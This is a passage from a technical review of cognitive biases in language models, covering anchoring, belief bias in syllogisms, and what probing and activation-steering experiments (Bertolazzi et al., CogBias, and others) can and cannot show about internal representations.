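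That is a reasonable interpretation, but a base model may also score near zero because it doesn't answer the question properly. Picking answers at random gives the same average score as judging without bias. Checking whether the base models chose sensibly on the neutral questions would help distinguish a hidden bias from a failure to do the task. If they didn't choose sensibly, some of the apparent effect of fine-tuning might come from better understanding of the question.

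The main analysis combined all 32 biases, so it can't establish the source of any particular one. Anchoring might depend heavily on instruction data even if most of the others do not. The results also cover only fine-tuning on example answers, not later training on human ratings or on problems with checkable solutions, which can change behaviour in other ways.

### Why an origin doesn't identify a process

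In ordinary text, a number just before a question is often relevant to the answer. A network that learns this regularity will usually predict the next word better, but it may also apply it to an irrelevant number, such as one from a slot machine. Pretraining could therefore lead to anchoring through any of the three processes: the network could raise the logits of nearby numbers, retrieve information that fits the number, or use the number as a first guess.

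A language model might also have learned anchoring from articles about it and might show the effect only when a prompt resembles a famous experiment. Valencia-Clavijo found that estimates usually still rose with the anchor when he changed the questions and the numbers, so it is less likely that the model was reciting the original results. But his prompts kept the same structure, with a random number followed by a comparison.

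Researchers could test the regularity directly by pretraining two small networks of the same design, one on ordinary text and the other on text in which the numbers before each question are swapped with numbers from unrelated passages. If networks learn to anchor from seeing relevant numbers, the second should anchor much less. Applying the Moon interventions to both networks would then show whether the training had changed the anchoring process or only its strength.

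A bias from pretraining isn't necessarily permanent. Fine-tuning removed most of Qwen3-32B's overreaction in forecasts, but Huang and colleagues had less success with anchoring. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations without the bias, the share of anchored questions fell only from 34.7 to 33.3 per cent. This drop understates any improvement because the second figure includes the training questions with their original results. The collection contained only 100 questions, so the small change could mean that anchoring is hard to remove or just that the training was too limited.

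## Believable conclusions taken for valid ones: what internal representations show

Activation patching can show where an irrelevant number affects a network, but not what information the number changes. Researchers can also look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to a particular property, such as whether a statement is true. They have used this method to study why language models accept invalid arguments that have believable conclusions.

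An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A conclusion is plausible, in the sense used here, if it is true in the real world. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give examples much like these:

- Valid, with a false conclusion: everything with fins lives in the desert, and dolphins have fins, so dolphins live in the desert.
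- Invalid, with a true conclusion: all flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers.

The second argument is invalid because the same reasoning would prove that cows are flowers.

People often reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and accept invalid arguments with believable ones, and so do many language models. Researchers call this a content effect or belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 language models and found that accuracy was 10.8 percentage points lower on average when logic and belief conflicted than when they agreed. The gap was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

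### Four explanations

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The language model can't track logical form | When conclusions are equally plausible, it accepts valid and invalid arguments equally often |
| It tracks form, but belief overrides this at the answer | The network contains correct information about validity even when the answer is wrong |
| It represents validity and plausibility in overlapping ways | Internal activity that signals one property also affects judgments of the other |
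| It reads "valid" as "true" | It judges the conclusion and ignores the premises |

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,280 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) and kept 30 per cent for testing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

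| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 97.7 |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 97.5 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.095 | 0.213 | 0.017 |

The content effect is how much more accurate a language model is when belief supports the correct answer, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. When Qwen2.5-32B answers directly, the difference is 39.1 percentage points for valid arguments and 30.5 for invalid ones, so its content effect is 0.348. A model that judged arguments only by whether their conclusions were believable would score 1.

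These results rule out the simplest versions of two explanations. When the conclusion was plausible, Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument but only 32.5 per cent of the invalid ones, so it was responding to form, or at least to a surface cue that correlates with form, such as the number of premises that begin with "some". It also judged most arguments correctly when validity and plausibility conflicted, so it wasn't consistently reading "valid" as "true".

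The sensitivity measure d′, used earlier for memory tests, here shows how well a model distinguishes valid from invalid arguments, separately from how readily it answers "valid". Calculated from these percentages, Qwen2.5-32B's d′ is about 2.9 for plausible conclusions and 2.3 for implausible ones. The model could therefore distinguish valid from invalid arguments in both cases, but it was much readier to answer "valid" when the conclusion was plausible. Psychologists have argued that belief bias in people is a similar shift in the threshold for saying "valid". The calculation assumes that threshold and sensitivity are separate, and *Represented but misread* (2026) found that this is approximately true in language models. Prompts designed to shift the threshold did so in all 14 comparisons where the answers had room to change, but they reliably changed d′ in only three.

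A shifted threshold could result from belief overriding logic, from overlapping representations, or from the model sometimes misreading the question. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from inside the network.

### Finding a direction for validity

At each layer, a network's activity at one token is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The difference between two points gives a direction. Researchers often use such directions to represent a property, and Bertolazzi and colleagues' procedure is a clear example:

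1. Give the language model each syllogism and record the activity at the last token before its answer.
2. Average the activity over the arguments it calls valid, and separately over those it calls invalid.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using 1,056 statements that the model had to label true or false. Both times, they grouped the items by the model's answers, whether or not those were correct, because they wanted to capture its judgment.

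Steering means adding such a direction to the network's activity while it runs. The researchers added the validity direction when a model would otherwise have answered "invalid" and subtracted it when the model would have answered "valid". This reversed nearly every answer when done in late layers, but almost none when done in early layers.

They compared the two directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites:

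similarity = sum of the products of matching numbers ÷ (length of first direction × length of second direction)

For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, and their similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity close to 0. In the two Qwen models, the directions for validity and plausibility had an average similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the layers where steering worked well. The validity direction had a similarity between −0.17 and 0.13 with the directions for two control properties (whether a request is harmless and whether one word names a broader category than another).

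Grouping by the model's own answers inflates this similarity when a conclusion's plausibility affects those answers. In Qwen2.5-32B's direct answers to the test questions, about 67 per cent of the arguments it classified as valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38 per cent of those it classified as invalid. This imbalance adds some plausibility to the validity direction. If the two underlying directions were unrelated and equally long, the imbalance alone would produce a similarity of about 0.29. It can't explain the whole result, because it almost disappears with step-by-step reasoning while the similarity remains. Averaging over equal numbers of plausible and implausible conclusions in each group would remove the problem.

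### Does more overlap mean more error?

Bertolazzi and colleagues then tested whether similarity predicts the content effect. They combined the ten language models with two prompting styles and three wordings, then excluded three combinations in which the model had not reasoned as instructed, leaving 57. Each increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (p = 0.017). Asking for direct answers instead of step-by-step reasoning added 0.188 to the effect.

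The mixture of plausible and implausible conclusions could produce part of this relationship, since it becomes more uneven as the content effect grows. The 57 combinations also come from only three families of language models. The three Qwen2.5 models had much larger content effects than the other models when they answered directly, so some other feature of that family could explain both its errors and its similarities.

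One of the three wordings asked about an argument's "logical soundness". In logic, a sound argument must have true premises as well as a valid form, so this wording encourages the confusion under study. But the content effect hardly varied across the wordings, which is mild evidence that wording was not its main cause.

### Adding plausibility to a judgment of validity

Similarity alone doesn't show that a network uses what the two directions share, so the researchers added the plausibility direction while a language model judged validity, and the validity direction while it judged plausibility. Each direction reversed many of the model's answers about the other property. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this reversed more than 75 per cent of answers. In Qwen3-4B, the figure was around half.

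A general push towards one answer can't explain reversals this frequent. Qwen2.5-32B originally labelled about 44 per cent of the test arguments valid, so a disturbance that made it answer "invalid" every time would reverse only those answers. The plausibility direction must have changed some answers from valid to invalid and others from invalid to valid.

The result follows fairly directly from the similarity, though. The validity direction runs from the average "invalid" answer to the average "valid" one, so the boundary between them should lie roughly halfway along it. Adding a plausibility direction of the same length with a similarity of 0.6 moves the activity 60 per cent of the way along the validity direction, just past that boundary. A control direction with a similarity of 0.13 would move it only 13 per cent. Steering with the control directions would test this reasoning, but the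 study used them only to compare similarities.

Cross-steering is good evidence that the two judgments share something the network uses late in its processing. This could be a representation of truth or a tendency to give an approving answer, since "valid" and "true" are both approving answers and "invalid" and "false" are both rejecting ones. The harmlessness control counts against a very general approval signal, because "harmless" also sounds approving, but it doesn't rule out a narrower one.

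In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from multiple-choice questions, then changed which letter stood for which answer. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the directions mostly kept favouring the old letters in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but followed the meaning in Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen2.5-7B result makes the validity study's results for Qwen models more credible, although those models answered with words rather than letters. On another task, taking the direction from a point before the answer options appeared removed 98 per cent of the letter effect.

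A similar test could ask the model yes-or-no questions about whether an argument is valid and whether a statement is *false*. If the overlap concerns truth, the two "yes" directions should be roughly opposite, whereas an approval signal would keep them similar.

The cross-influence therefore favours overlapping representations over fully separate ones, but it does not rule out the override explanation. A network could work out logical form separately in earlier layers and confuse it with belief only in the later layers, where the answer forms. The cross-influence does not rule out partial misreading either, because a model that sometimes takes "valid" to mean "true" would naturally use the same activity for both.

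### Fewer errors with the same overlap

Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect but did not significantly change the similarity across the ten models (p = 0.625). If the similarity causes the errors, it is puzzling that the errors can nearly disappear while the similarity remains.

Possibly, belief has the same effect with or without reasoning, but reasoning strengthens the logical evidence against it. Suppose the network answers "valid" when its total evidence is above 0. The logic of the argument about roses might contribute −1 and its true conclusion +1.5, for a total of 0.5 and a wrong answer. If reasoning strengthens the logical evidence to −4, the total is −2.5 and the answer is right. The researchers' plots fit this explanation, since many direct answers lie near the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", while answers after reasoning lie further away.

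It is also possible that the activity at the last token mostly reflects the answer the model is about to give. The directions would then be similar with or without reasoning because the answers are similar. Cross-steering still worked after the model had finished its written reasoning, so it can change the answer without changing the reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest tracing both properties through the whole generated text, which could help distinguish these possibilities.

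Written reasoning doesn't always help. Maraia and colleagues used a score out of 100 that falls when a conclusion's believability affects accuracy. Step-by-step prompting raised Mistral 7B's score only from 30 to 34.

### Correcting the error by steering

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the content effect. They subtracted a model's average activity in the plausibility task from its average activity in the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5, and added it to the model's activity while it judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, meaning that errors depended much less on belief, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent.

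The researchers regard this as further evidence for overlapping representations. But the difference between the two tasks also includes their different instructions, so adding it may only have made the model more likely to treat the question as one about validity. That would fit the misreading explanation equally well.

*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that correct information about validity is available inside a network. Adding a fixed direction to Llama 3.2 3B's activity raised its accuracy on invalid arguments but lowered it on valid ones, and subtracting the direction did the reverse. The researchers then compared the network's activity on each new argument with its activity on labelled examples, and used the closest matches to decide whether to add or subtract.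 This raised accuracy from 77.8 to 92.6 per cent.

The activity must have contained information that the model's answers did not use, as the override explanation predicts. But some of the information about validity came from the labelled examples. A network that encodes the pattern "all, all, some" doesn't necessarily encode whether the pattern is valid, and matching it to a labelled example would add that information. Testing the method on argument forms missing from the examples would show how much the network itself had computed about validity.

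These findings don't explain how the overlap arose. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that most valid arguments in training text also have true premises, so a language model is rarely trained on valid reasoning from false ones. They did not examine the training data or train a model on different text, so the conjecture remains untested.

### Four families of bias in CogBias

*CogBias* applies similar methods to a much wider range of errors, which it sorts into four families: judgment biases, such as anchoring; information-processing biases, such as choosing a product because it comes first; social biases, such as relying on stereotypes when the facts are insufficient; and response biases, such as favouring the first option in an opinion survey.

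The study trained probes on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The first probes were almost perfect, but they had mainly learned to detect a debiasing instruction that only some of the prompts contained. In a better design, every prompt contained guidance that either encouraged or discouraged the use of a mental shortcut. The new probes averaged 97.8 per cent accuracy.

This is still weak evidence that the networks represent bias. The probes' labels recorded which guidance the prompt contained, not whether the answer was biased, so a probe could succeed just by distinguishing the phrase "often provide reliable indicators" from "do not reliably predict". A more convincing test would keep the prompt wording the same throughout and check whether a probe can predict which answers will be biased.

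Probes trained on one language model were right 49.7 per cent of the time on the other, no better than guessing. The steering directions were also unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.01. These results could have occurred even if the two models represent bias in the same way, because there is no reason to expect separately trained networks to use the same numbers for the same thing. A fairer test would first use unrelated text to fit a mapping from one network's activity to the other's.

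Steering reduced the bias scores by 26 to 32 per cent. But when the researchers replaced the learned directions with random ones of the same size, the bias fell by about as much:

| Family | Llama, learned | Llama, random | Qwen, learned | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Social | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
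| Response | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and random directions did slightly better in three cases. Directions from one family also worked almost as well on the others. *CogBias* acknowledges that a general disturbance could explain these results, but still argues that the learned directions capture something relevant to bias because their average effect was slightly larger, which is weak evidence.

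General damage to the model is a likely explanation. A model that can no longer answer easy questions may stop following an anchor without judging any better. In a preliminary test with easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 6.7 per cent at a steering strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1 and above. The comparison with random directions used a strength of 1.5.

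The finding that Llama kept its other abilities comes from a strength of 0.1, at which its bias scores fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. Llama's larger reductions required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0.

### What makes steering evidence convincing

Even a precise correction may not identify the cause of an error. If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too high, resetting the dial will correct it whether the spring is worn or someone set the dial wrongly. Similarly, steering a language model towards "invalid" can make it accept fewer believable arguments, whatever caused it to accept them.

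Intervening with random directions of the same size shows how much any disturbance would change the outcome. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), reversing a learned direction for correctness changed the outcome by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. Several random directions are better than one, because a single one can have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the frequency of the target behaviour by 7 to 8 points. Relative to the random direction, the learned one still raised the frequency by 24 points and lowered it by 18, and it is hard to attribute both an increase and a decrease to damage.

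Unrelated tasks help to detect damage from steering that the main test misses. Steering Gemma 2 9B reduced Valentino and colleagues' measure of the content effect from 8.5 to 1.9, but the same steering lowered the model's accuracy on another reasoning test from 62.2 to 52.2 per cent.

A direction can pass all these tests and still work differently from the network's normal process. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that learned directions clearly outperformed random ones, directions from shuffled labels, and disturbances that were equally disruptive on unrelated prompts, but it includes the caveat that this doesn't make a direction the network's unique representation of a behaviour. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that successful steering on two language tasks needed directions 26 and 77 times as large as the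 network's natural change. This objection about size doesn't apply to Bertolazzi and colleagues' cross-steering, which used the directions at their original size.

Shih and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether an edit worked, which checks that later steps use the altered information correctly. They trained language models to track a changing state, then altered the internal record of that state halfway through. The models usually applied the next move to the altered state, so the edit had changed the state they were computing from as well as the answer.

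Researchers could run a similar test with the argument about roses. They could add the plausibility direction only while a language model reads the argument, then ask the model for a counterexample. If adding the direction has changed the model's judgment of validity, the model should be less able to point out that cows need water too. If it still gives the counterexample easily but calls the argument valid, the direction probably affects only the answer.
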